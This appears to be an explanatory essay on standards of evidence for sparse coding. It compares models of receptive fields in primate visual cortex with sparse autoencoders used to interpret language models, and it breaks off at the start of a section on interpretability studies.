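# Sparse coding in the brain and in language models: standards of evidence

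## Sparse coding and the claims made about language models

A sparse code represents each input by activating only a few of many available units. Neuroscientists have tested for three decades whether the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process input from the eyes, represents images this way. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, now apply almost the same mathematics to language models. They use it to split a model's internal activity into parts that a person can name, and some also claim that the model itself represents text with sparse features that have one meaning each. But the two fields make different claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

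### Efficient coding and the sparse coding objective

The physiologist Horace Barlow supplied the starting idea. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he compared sensory pathways to a bird's wing. Someone who did not know that birds fly could describe the wing's feathers and muscles in detail without knowing what it was for. Barlow wanted to state what a sensory relay does as briefly as one can say that a wing is for flying, and he found such a statement in Claude Shannon's information theory. Natural images and sounds are redundant because one part of the signal predicts other parts, so neurons could recode the signal to carry the same information more efficiently. The psychologist Fred Attneave had published much the same idea in 1954. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow proposed that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely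 as possible with as few active neurons as possible.

Barlow later gave up the claim that the brain compresses its sensory input. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) points out that the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while V1 alone has perhaps a billion neurons. Spreading a signal over roughly 500 times as many cells does not compress it. Barlow still held that the brain exploits statistical regularities in its input, which may well take more neurons. A sparse code fits that arrangement because it uses many neurons with few active at once, although Barlow saw no convincing evidence for the large reserve of nearly silent neurons that the original economy argument would need.

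In 1996 the idea became an optimisation problem. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described each small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns from a fixed set, the dictionary. They looked for the dictionary that allows good descriptions with few patterns per patch. In a companion paper, Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, write the quantity to minimise as

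$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where

- $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the image at position $(x,y)$;
- $\phi_i(x,y)$ is dictionary element $i$, itself a small image;
- $a_i$ is the weight on that element, which changes from image to image and stands for the activity of unit $i$;
- $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of $a_i$ (the square root of its mean square), which puts all units on one scale;
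- $S$ is a penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy.

The first sum is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the weighted patterns are from the real image. The second sum favours descriptions in which a few weights are large and the rest are near zero. Olshausen and Field tried several forms of $S$, including the absolute value $|x|$ and $\log(1+x^2)$, and got similar results. These penalties favour few active units. For example, the weight pairs $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have the same total power, but with $\sigma_i = 1$ the absolute-value penalty is 1 for the first pair and about 1.41 for the second. The logarithmic penalty is 0.69 for the first and 0.81 for the second. The penalty can also be interpreted as a prior belief that most possible causes are absent from any given image.

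Minimising $E$ takes two nested steps. For each image, the dictionary stays fixed while the weights change until they settle:

$$\dot a_i = \eta\Big[b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_i}S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\Big]$$

Here $\dot a_i$ is the rate of change of the weight, $\eta$ is a rate constant, and $b_i$ measures how well element $i$ matches the image. $C_{ij}$ measures how much elements $i$ and $j$ overlap, and the last term, with $S'$ the slope of the penalty, pulls activity towards zero. The middle term, which matters most for what follows, makes each unit's activity depend on that of every unit with an overlapping pattern, so similar units compete to describe the same piece of the image. After many images, the dictionary elements shift slightly to reduce the remaining error, and the cycle repeats.

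The dictionary can be overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than the input has dimensions. Many sets of weights then rebuild the same image equally well, and the penalty determines which set is used. The 1996 model, trained on photographs of natural scenes, produced dictionary elements that resemble the receptive fields of V1 cells (the region and pattern of stimulation that changes a cell's firing). This result is why neuroscientists took sparse coding seriously.

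### Why a sparse code might be useful

*Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) lists four possible advantages of sparse coding: more storage in associative memory, a more explicit representation of structure in natural signals, easier readout by later stages, and lower energy use.

The energy argument has the most concrete numbers. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimated that the energy supply of human cortex supports an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, about 1 neuron in 312 can signal strongly at any moment, with all the others silent. *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding* rejects the estimate because it relies on measurements of energy use per spike in cold-blooded animals, whose spikes are much less efficient than those of mammals. This objection probably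 matters less than it seems to. In Lennie's breakdown, sending the spike through the cell and along its axon takes about 39% of the energy, and most of the rest goes to synaptic current. Even if propagation used no energy, the figure would rise only to about 1 in 180. Lennie's own check with deliberately extreme parameters raises the average to 0.94 spikes per second, or roughly 1 neuron in 53. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with a cortex in which half the cells are strongly active.

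Sparse codes are a compromise between capacity and ease of readout. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, arranges codes by their activity ratio, the fraction of units active at once. They range from local codes, with one active unit per item, like the keys on a keyboard, to dense codes, with about half the units active, like the binary codes that computers use for letters. With 100 units, a local code can label 100 items, a code with exactly five active units has about 75 million patterns, and a dense code has about $10^{30}$. However, Olshausen, in *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, rates dense codes difficult to read out and sparse codes easy. One reason, according to Földiák, is that a single layer of simple connections can learn a much larger share of all possible input-output associations when the patterns are sparse.

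Barlow's later work adds another version of the readout argument. An animal needs to know how often events happen, and counting an event is easiest when some unit is active for that event and little else. In Barlow's simpler model, counting 1,000 different states efficiently takes roughly 1,000 units, even though 10 binary units are enough to give each state its own label.

The memory argument for sparse coding is that it reduces interference, so new memories overwrite fewer old ones. Suppose a network stores an association by changing the synapses between active input cells and active output cells. If a fraction $f$ of the cells is active on each side, one association involves a fraction $f^2$ of the synapses. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this is one synapse in 10,000 when 1%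 of cells are active and a quarter of all synapses when half are. In the paper's model, capacity keeps rising as output patterns get sparser, but it rises and then falls as input patterns get sparser, so more sparseness is not always better.

Sparse codes also have drawbacks. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* describes them as wasteful of neurons and extremely sensitive to damage, whereas Földiák rates their fault tolerance as high. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how sparse the code is, since losing one cell erases an item that only that cell represents but barely affects an item represented by fifty cells.

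These reasons why evolution might have favoured sparse codes in brains apply only partly to language models, where the case for sparsity starts from a different argument. The energy argument hardly applies at all, because in an ordinary dense layer the hardware does the same multiplications whether or not an activation is zero.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, its activations. Trying to interpret a layer by finding what makes each neuron fire often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated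 meanings, like this one, is called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one is called monosemantic.

One proposed explanation, superposition, is that the model represents more features (properties of the text) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) defines superposition as a linear map from features to activations in which at least some feature directions are not at right angles to each other.

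Superposition works well as long as few features are active together, as an example with three features in two dimensions shows. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, and we read each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction and replacing negative values with zero. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero, so the readout is exact. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5, so the readout identifies the right features but halves their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

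The theory of compressed sensing generalizes this. If at most $K$ of $N$ features are active at once, then $M$ dimensions are enough to recover them with high probability when $M$ exceeds a constant times $K\log(N/K)$. If we set the constant to 1 for illustration and assume 50 active features, 4,096 possible features need about 220 dimensions and 131,072 need about 394, so 32 times as many features need less than twice as many dimensions. Doubling the number active at once to 100 raises the second figure to about 718. The number of features active together therefore limits the model much more than the total number of features does.

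If features are in superposition, recovering them from the activations is a sparse coding problem, with the activation vector in the place of the image. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. Each unit is a latent. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the activity of latent $i$ from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

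$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, the pattern that it detects, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are constant offsets that training adjusts. A decoder then rebuilds the activations, using a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length 1 for each latent:

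$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Up to scaling, the loss that training minimises over many activation vectors is

$$L = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

This is the 1996 objective again, as a side-by-side comparison makes plain.

| | Sparse coding model, 1996 | Sparse autoencoder, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | image patch $I$ | activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ |
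| Dictionary | patterns $\phi_i$ | decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ |
| Weights | $a_i$, positive or negative | $f_i$, zero or positive |
| Accuracy term | squared error | squared error |
| Activity penalty | several forms, one of them the absolute value | absolute value |
| Finding the weights | repeated adjustment until they settle | one pass through the encoder |

Apart from the restriction to positive weights, the last row is the real change. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, put it formally: an SAE solves the sparse coding problem under the added constraint that the weights come from one particular encoder, and the best solution under that constraint need not be the best solution overall. With the ReLU encoder, each latent computes its activity without any reference to what the other latents are doing. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the $C_{ij}$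 term. (Latents do affect each other during training, because they share one reconstruction error.)

Bricken and colleagues accepted this for two reasons. A one-pass encoder is fast enough for very large datasets, and they trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that iterative methods might recover information from the activations that the language model itself cannot use. That worry is reasonable, but Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that SAEs of this kind recover sparse features less well than the best possible method, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible.

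### Four claims that need separate evidence

When people say that a brain area or a language model "uses a sparse code", they may mean any of the following:

- Activity is sparse: few units respond to any one input.
- The system is optimised for sparseness: evolution, development or training has pushed it towards low activity at a given accuracy, as in the objective above.
- The system reaches its code by competition: active units suppress others that would describe the same part of the input.
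- Each unit has one meaning.

Sparse activity is the easiest of these to measure, but it does not imply the others. For example, 200 words could be assigned at random to 100 units, two to each, with a unit firing whenever either of its words appears. Each word would then activate 1 unit in 100, and each unit would respond to 1 word in 100, so the code would be very sparse by either measure. But the random assignment would not have been optimised, and the code would be poor by the 1996 objective because the two words in each pair would be indistinguishable. The units would not compete, since removing one would not change how the other 99 respond. Most units would also respond to two unrelated words, such as "piano" and "Tuesday". If each pair consisted of synonyms instead, each unit would have one meaning, yet every measurement of sparseness would be the same. Földiák makes the same point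 about neurons, noting that a code that assigns random subsets of units to items can be exactly as sparse as one in which every unit stands for a meaningful property.

Real systems can also have some of these properties without the others. Olshausen and Field ran their settling process with a random, untrained dictionary and still got activity that was peaked around zero with heavy tails. Its kurtosis, a standard measure of that shape, was 7, compared with 20 after training. Competition and a penalty had therefore produced fairly sparse activity without a dictionary learned from images. Földiák describes an earlier network that learns a sparse code from local rules alone: connections that strengthen between co-active cells, mutual inhibition and an adjustable threshold. It has competition and sparse activity but doesn't explicitly minimise any measure of sparseness. An energy limit like Lennie's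 could also keep cortical activity low without cortex minimising anything that resembles $E$.

Interpretability depends most on the step from sparse activity to single meanings, and Bricken and colleagues found a counterexample to it. They trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the sparsest possible code, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this using a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the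 polysemantic neuron, because it gives better predictions.

This calculation depends on the loss that language models use for predicting tokens. SAEs use squared error, under which the monosemantic solution can do as well or better, so the calculation does not show that SAE latents must be polysemantic. It does show that measuring low activity is not a substitute for testing what the units respond to.

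### Whose units are sparse?

A neuroscientist who measures sparseness in V1 records from neurons that the animal already has, and may find that their activity is sparse or dense. An SAE's latents are part of the researcher's tool. The researcher chooses how many there are and how heavily to penalise activity, and training then adjusts the latents until few of them are active. L0, the average number of latents active on an input, is therefore largely set by the researcher. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons of one language model.

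The equivalent procedure in neuroscience would be to record from several hundred V1 cells, fit a sparse coding model to their firing rates, and report that the fitted weights are sparse. That would be very weak evidence that V1 uses a sparse code. The fit would still provide some information, because some data are easier than others to reconstruct from a few elements, so the reconstruction error at a given L0 depends on the activations. But that information comes from comparing the error with the error on suitable control data, not from the sparseness of the latents.

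Olshausen and Field's dictionary was also an analyst's tool, but physiologists had already recorded from V1 cells, so it could be compared with independent data. Nobody has an independent recording of the features in an ordinary language model. People commonly call latents "features", which makes this lack of evidence easy to miss because the word assumes that each latent matches something the model represents. Bricken and colleagues also use the word this way, but they take no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

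The concepts researchers find also depend on the type of SAE they use. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ most strongly driven latents and sets the others to zero. This restores a crude form of competition, but it also fixes the number of active latents, whether a concept takes up one dimension or several. Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs systematically miss concepts that violate their built-in assumptions. The days of the week may be one such concept, because some language models arrange them in a circle, which takes up a plane rather than a single direction.

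Latents can still be useful as evidence about the model. The SAE loss in *Towards Monosemanticity* rewards accurate reconstruction and low activity, but does not take into account how a latent's direction affects the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues could therefore use those effects to check the latents they found. They could not use sparseness in the same way, because the loss already rewards it.

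## Receptive fields predicted from natural images

The comparison of Olshausen and Field's dictionary with V1 mostly concerns simple cells. By 1996, physiologists had been mapping the receptive fields of these cells for more than three decades. A simple cell responds roughly in proportion to a weighted sum of the light falling on its receptive field, with positive weights in some places and negative in others. Its field is localised (it covers a small part of the scene), oriented (the positive and negative regions form parallel stripes at some angle) and band-pass (the stripes have a limited range of widths). If V1 is optimised for sparseness on natural images, the elements of a sparse dictionary for natural images should have these properties too.

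### Training a dictionary on photographs

Several earlier attempts used principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions, all at right angles to one another, along which image patches vary most. When Olshausen and Field applied PCA to patches of 8 × 8 pixels, most of the 64 resulting patterns spread across the whole patch and did not resemble any known cortical receptive field. They got patterns that looked the same from noise with the amplitudes of natural images at every spatial frequency but scrambled phases, which leaves no lines or edges. PCA uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which are the same in the noise as in the photographs, so it cannot detect the structure that distinguishes edges from noise.

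Before training the sparse coding model, Olshausen and Field whitened their photographs, which means that they evened out the amplitudes of coarse and fine structure. In natural images, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency $f$. A pattern with 100 cycles across the picture has about a hundredth of the amplitude of a pattern with one cycle, and a ten-thousandth of the power. Squared error would therefore depend almost entirely on broad areas of light and dark. The filter they used multiplies the amplitude at each frequency by

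$$R(f) = f\,e^{-(f/f_0)^4}, \qquad f_0 = 200 \text{ cycles per picture}$$

The factor $f$ cancels the natural fall-off in amplitude. The exponential suppresses the finest detail, where the square pixel grid creates artefacts. For an image whose amplitude falls exactly as $1/f$, the filtered amplitude is 94% of its maximum at 100 cycles per picture, 37% at 200 and 7% at 256, the highest frequency that a row of 512 pixels can carry.

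The program trained on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, drawn from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 pixels square. The dictionary's 192 elements started as random patterns and changed slightly after every 100 patches, until they stopped changing at around 400,000 patches. There were fewer elements than pixels in a patch, but the filter had removed much of the variation in the patches. Only about 48% of the possible spatial frequencies lie below $f_0$, which suggests about 120 effective dimensions, so the dictionary was probably modestly overcomplete.

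Nearly all the trained elements were localised, oriented and band-pass, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Intuitively, this is because a few short striped patterns placed along an edge can describe it with much less activity than single pixels or gratings that fill the patch. An edge spans many pixels, and a sharp edge contains many frequencies, so it takes many gratings to describe.

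Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images with known components. Images made of scattered pixels gave a dictionary of single pixels, images made of a few gratings gave gratings, and images made of overlapping striped patches gave those patches. This control means that the stripes learned from photographs came from the photographs, since the same algorithm learns something else from other images.

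The numerical comparison with real cells was brief. The elements had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Olshausen and Field described typical simple cells as having a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and a length about twice the width, and called the agreement reasonable. In their companion paper, they put the bandwidths of most cells between 1 and 2 octaves, so the model's average was near the lower end of that range. They also listed what the model left out, including cells that prefer one direction of motion and the strongly nonlinear complex cells.

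### Measuring the shapes of receptive fields

Averages can agree even when the populations behind them look quite different. A stricter test needs a description of each receptive field's shape, and the usual one is the Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope:

$$h(x',y') = A\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right]\cos(2\pi f x' + \phi)$$

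Here $x'$ runs across the stripes and $y'$ along them, both measured from the centre of the field. $A$ is the strength, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the widths of the envelope in the two directions, $f$ is the frequency of the stripes, and the phase $\phi$ determines where the stripes fall within the envelope.

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, reduced the shape of each receptive field to two numbers, $n_x = \sigma_x f$ and $n_y = \sigma_y f$, which give the size of the envelope in units of one stripe cycle. Moving, rotating or enlarging a field leaves both numbers unchanged, so we can use them to compare a monkey's cells with a model whose pixels have no fixed size in degrees. If we treat the envelope as ending two standard deviations from the centre, it covers $4n_x$ cycles. A field with $n_x = 0.1$ covers less than half a cycle and can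 look like a single blob, while one with $n_x = 0.5$ covers two cycles, or about four alternating stripes.

Ringach recorded from V1 in anaesthetised macaques while showing each cell a rapid random sequence of gratings. Correlating the cell's spikes with the gratings gives each grating a weight, and the weighted sum of the gratings is an estimate of the receptive field. The eyes must stay still during this procedure because, for a cell that prefers 4 cycles per degree, a drift of a thirtieth of a degree shifts the stripes by 48 degrees of phase. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements, mainly because of concerns about eye movement, and kept 70 cells.

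The model's fields also needed care, because the pattern that a unit contributes to the reconstruction is not the pattern that best drives it. Ringach derives an approximation for small stimuli. If the columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary elements, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mu$ is a small positive constant, the receptive fields are the rows of

$$(\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi + \mu I)^{-1}\,\Phi^{\mathsf T}$$

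When no two elements overlap, $\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi$ is diagonal and each field is just a scaled copy of its element. When elements do overlap, the inverse makes each unit's field depend on the elements of the others. The approximation correlated at 0.89 with fields that Olshausen had obtained by simulating a mapping experiment on the full model, and Ringach used the simulated fields for the comparison. (The encoder and decoder directions of an SAE latent can differ in the same way, so someone who wants to know what a latent detects should not look only at its decoder direction.)

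The macaque cells lay close to a single curve in the plane of $n_x$ and $n_y$, running from blobs near the origin to fields with several stripes. Most fields from the sparse coding model lay to the right of the macaque cells because they had too many stripes. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for a dictionary whose weights are as statistically independent as possible, also produced fields with too many stripes, and nearly all of its fields had the same shape. Neither method produced many blobs, though blob-like fields are common in macaque V1.

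The averages from 1996 already showed signs of this. For a Gabor function, bandwidth at half the peak amplitude depends only on $n_x$. The model's average of 1.1 octaves corresponds to an $n_x$ of about 0.51, or roughly 2.1 cycles under the envelope, while the real cells' average of 1.5 octaves corresponds to about 0.39, or roughly 1.6 cycles. The two averages seemed to agree reasonably well, but the mismatch became clear once Ringach plotted individual cells.

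Ringach did not think that this refuted sparse coding. The predicted shapes depend on the modeller's choice of images, filtering and algorithm, and on whether the images are stills or film. Nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. Squared error may also be the wrong measure of accuracy, or simple cells may not represent the whole image. He put his measurements online as a benchmark for later models.

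### Models that fit more of the shapes

Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer published one such model in 2007, the sparse-set coding network. It penalises the number of active units, whereas the 1996 model penalises the amount of activity. For example, an absolute-value penalty is 1 for a single unit at strength 1 and also 1 for ten units at strength 0.1, but a penalty on the count is ten times larger for the ten units. Rehn and Sommer's network learned small unoriented blobs and long edge detectors as well as the familiar striped patches. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) wrote in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* that it was the only sparse coding algorithm up to then whose fields agreed quantitatively with V1.

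It is less clear that the new penalty was responsible. Zylberberg and colleagues also mention a model that keeps the absolute-value penalty but has four times as many units as pixels. Judged by eye, it produces the same variety of shapes, so a larger dictionary might have been enough to fix much of the mismatch that Ringach found.

Both of these models have a biological problem, which is also present in the 1996 model. Suppose that unit $i$ fires $n_i$ times for an image, that $X_k$ is the brightness of pixel $k$, and that $Q_{ik}$ is the strength of the connection from that pixel to the unit. The standard learning rule is then

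$$\Delta Q_{ik} \propto n_i\Big(X_k - \sum_j n_j Q_{jk}\Big)$$

The sum runs over every unit in the network, so a single synapse would need information about the activity and connections of all the other units. It is hard to see how a real synapse could get this information.

Zylberberg and colleagues built a network, SAILnet, that avoids this. Its units accumulate input over time, fire a spike on reaching a threshold, and then reset. Each spike inhibits other units (lateral inhibition). After each batch of images, three rules adjust the network:

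$$\Delta\theta_i \propto n_i - p, \qquad \Delta W_{ij} \propto n_i n_j - p^2, \qquad \Delta Q_{ik} \propto n_i\,(X_k - n_i Q_{ik})$$

- The threshold $\theta_i$ rises when a unit fires more than the target $p$ and falls when it fires less.
- The inhibition $W_{ij}$ between two units grows when they fire together more often than independent units would.
- The input connection $Q_{ik}$ moves towards the images that make the unit fire.

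Every quantity in these rules is available at the synapse or cell that changes. Zylberberg and colleagues show that the third rule approximates the standard one when activity is sparse and uncorrelated. In their reconstruction example, 1,536 units produced about 75 spikes per patch, or roughly 0.05 each. For two uncorrelated units, the average of $n_i n_j$ is about 0.0024, while the average of $n_i^2$ is at least 0.05 because spikes come in whole numbers. Each missing term is therefore small, but there are 1,535 of them, so sparseness alone does not justify dropping their sum. For the approximation to hold, the positive and negative connections from any one pixel must also roughly cancel.

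After training on whitened patches of 16 × 16 pixels, SAILnet had the same three kinds of field as Rehn and Sommer's network. To compare the model with macaques, Zylberberg and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to its fields and to 250 macaque fields supplied by Ringach. They dropped fields that the function fitted badly or that were centred too close to the edge of the patch. This left 299 of the model's 1,536 units and 116 of the 250 macaque cells. On a plot of $n_x$ against $n_y$, the model's points cover the area that the macaque points occupy.

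That is an improvement on the models Ringach tested, but this plot does not establish that SAILnet accounts for the full diversity of simple-cell shapes. The comparison uses about a fifth of the model's units and less than half of the cells. The goodness-of-fit criterion was also looser for the cells, because noise in the large empty areas of the macaque maps inflates the error. Some of the excluded fields may have a shape that no Gabor function fits, such as a bright centre with a dark surround. Even where the model's fields cover the same area of the plot as the cells' fields, the model may not produce each shape as often as V1 does.

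*Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more biologically realistic model. It has 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons, and, as in cortex, no neuron both excites and inhibits others. The input is spikes from 512 simulated cells of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to V1. Half of these cells signal light and half signal dark. The synapses change according to the relative timing of spikes, following rules that physiologists have observed in experiments. The model does not compute a reconstruction error or a sparseness penalty.

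The excitatory neurons nevertheless learned blobs and striped patches after 120,000 image presentations. A Gabor function fitted 369 of the 400 with an error below 10%, a much larger share than in SAILnet. The fitted shapes fall within the range seen in cat and macaque cells, though the model has no neurons in some parts of that range.

Ruslim and colleagues say that sparseness emerged in their network without being imposed. This is true in that no rule rewards sparseness directly, but they did set a target of 2 spikes per second for every excitatory neuron, which is less than one spike per image on average. A low average rate does not by itself make a neuron selective, since the neuron could fire equally rarely to every image. But the low target clearly helps, because when they raised it in steps up to 20 spikes per second, the neurons became less selective and their receptive fields became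 more alike.

### Other learning rules give similar filters

Many other procedures produce similar fields, which is a problem if the aim is to show that V1 minimises something like $E$. ICA produces localised, oriented filters, although it gets the distribution of shapes wrong. The Ruslim model produces similar fields using timing rules and a firing-rate target.

*Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* (Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst, 2012) starts instead from the Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro (BCM) rule. Under this rule, a neuron strengthens its active inputs when its response is above a threshold and weakens them when the response is below it. The threshold rises and falls with the neuron's recent activity. The rule uses no error signal, and Willmore and colleagues doubt that reconstructing the input is a goal of vision.

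Willmore and colleagues trained 256 model neurons on patches from 64 photographs. With the plain BCM rule, in which each neuron learns alone, the fields had light and dark stripes, but most were very long and lined up in the same direction. Nearly all the neurons had learned the same dominant features. The researchers then divided each neuron's response by a measure of the whole population's activity, which physiologists call contrast normalisation. The fields now covered a much wider range of orientations, and the researchers described the resulting code as sparse and overcomplete. The result depended on two constants that set the strength of the division. When these were similar, the fields looked like those of simple cells, but when they were very different, the network learned either blurry patterns that filled the patch or what looked like noise.

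This suggests that striped fields are easy to get in individual units, and that it is harder to get a population that covers the whole range of features. So plots of a whole population, like Ringach's, are better evidence than selected attractive examples. But even good coverage does not identify the mechanism, because contrast normalisation, SAILnet's learned inhibition and the competition in the 1996 model can all keep units from learning the same feature.

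*Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) explains why the methods agree. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when its input and the neuron's output are active together. In the nonlinear version, the change in strength is proportional to the input times a curved function of the output. The paper shows that sparse coding, ICA and a range of plastic neural network models can be rewritten in this form, and that a broad class of curved functions produces oriented fields on natural images.

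Suppose, for example, that whitening has given every direction in the input a variance of 1. Along direction A, the output is always +1 or −1. Along direction B, it is zero 99% of the time and +10 or −10 otherwise, so the variance is still 1. A linear Hebbian rule is sensitive only to variance, so it favors neither direction. If the curve makes the weight change grow with the cube of the output, the rule instead increases the average fourth power of the output, which is 1 for A and 100 for B. It therefore favors B, the direction with rare, large responses. On photographs, short striped filters have responses like B's, because most patches have no edge at the right place and angle.

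The sparse coding penalty also favours directions like B, as do many functions that are not sparseness penalties. The match between model and cortex is therefore good evidence that V1 is adapted to structure in natural images beyond pairwise correlations. It is much weaker evidence that V1 minimises any particular objective, and typical filter shapes hardly help in choosing between sparse coding and ICA.

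### How independent was the prediction?

The best defence of the 1996 result is that all 49,152 numbers in the 192-element dictionary were learned from photographs, and none were fitted to neural data. By contrast, describing 70 cells with Gabor functions takes eight fitted numbers per cell and does not explain why their receptive fields have those shapes. The 1996 result also did not depend on one particular formula for the penalty, since several gave similar results.

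This is arguably not a prediction in the strictest sense, because everyone already knew what simple cells' receptive fields looked like. Several groups had trained other algorithms on natural images hoping to get such fields, and when those algorithms failed, modellers tried different ones. After Ringach's measurements, they tried new penalties and larger dictionaries. No one adjusted individual weights to match neurons, but what modellers knew about the neurons did influence which models they kept.

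The results also depend on the modeller's choice of filter. Willmore and colleagues point out that real retinal cells filter out coarse structure more gradually than the whitening filter does and do not seem to boost fine detail as strongly. When they ran ICA on images processed with a more realistic retinal filter, only about the first half of the resulting fields were localised in orientation and spatial frequency. Their normalised BCM rule did learn plausible fields from the same images, so the general approach can work with realistic filtering, but it is a slight exaggeration to credit the fields to "image statistics alone".

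A match is more convincing on a property that nobody selected the model for, and symmetry may be one. A receptive field can be even, like a bright bar between two dark ones, or odd, like a bright bar beside a dark one. Earlier studies in cats had reported even, odd and intermediate fields equally often, but Ringach found that macaque cells cluster near even and odd symmetry, and that the sharply tuned cells tend to be odd. The sparse coding fields also tend to be odd. Ringach did not find this very surprising, because subtracting neighbouring points is a simple way to get sparse responses. This is probably another property that rival rules would share.

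In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) also made predictions about how cells respond from moment to moment, which cannot be inferred from filter shapes. Units with overlapping elements compete, so a unit's response is not a fixed weighted sum of the pixels. This could explain the mild nonlinearities of simple cells.

The image-based account also leaves open when receptive fields become fitted to natural images. Ruslim and colleagues note that some mammals have weak orientation maps soon after birth, too early for visual experience to have produced them. Waves of spontaneous activity in the retina before birth are a likely cause. Fully tuned Gabor-like fields appear later. A dictionary learned from photographs would match the shape of these fields equally well whether evolution, early development, visual experience or some mixture produced them.

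### Which cells physiologists record

The recorded cells are not a fair sample of V1, though all of these comparisons treat them as one. Ringach's sample contains only simple cells, and only those whose receptive fields he could measure while the eyes were stable. He also left out cells whose stripes shifted during the response, most of which preferred one direction of motion. These choices made sense for measuring shape accurately, but they exclude many of the cells that the simple account would have the most trouble explaining.

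A less visible bias arises because an electrode outside a cell detects it by its spikes, so an experimenter is likely to miss a cell that stays silent during the search. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cells are selective, each responding to one stimulus in 1,000, and the other 100 are unselective, each responding to one in 10. After 100 random stimuli, the experimenter would have seen a response from about 86 of the selective cells and nearly all of the unselective ones. The unselective cells would make up about 54% of the sample, though they are only 10% of the population.

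This bias is a particular problem for testing sparse coding, because the theory predicts many highly selective cells, which this method misses. The lack of evidence for Barlow's large reserve of nearly silent neurons may partly reflect the same problem. A model can also match every receptive field in a published sample and still be wrong about most of V1. Or it can fail to match the sample because the sample over-represents cells that respond to many stimuli. The bias is hard to correct by reanalysing the same recordings, since the missing cells left no data. Correcting it requires methods that detect cells whether or not they fire.

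## Interpretable features found in language models

Interpretability researchers can read every activation of a language model on any text, so unlike physiologists with electrodes, they do not overlook units that rarely fire. But they have nothing like the published maps of simple cells to compare a dictionary with. Their main evidence that SAE latents match something in the model is that people, or other language models, can read the text that activates a latent and write a short label that fits, such as "Arabic script" or "apostrophes". The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers test the labels.

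### The founding studies

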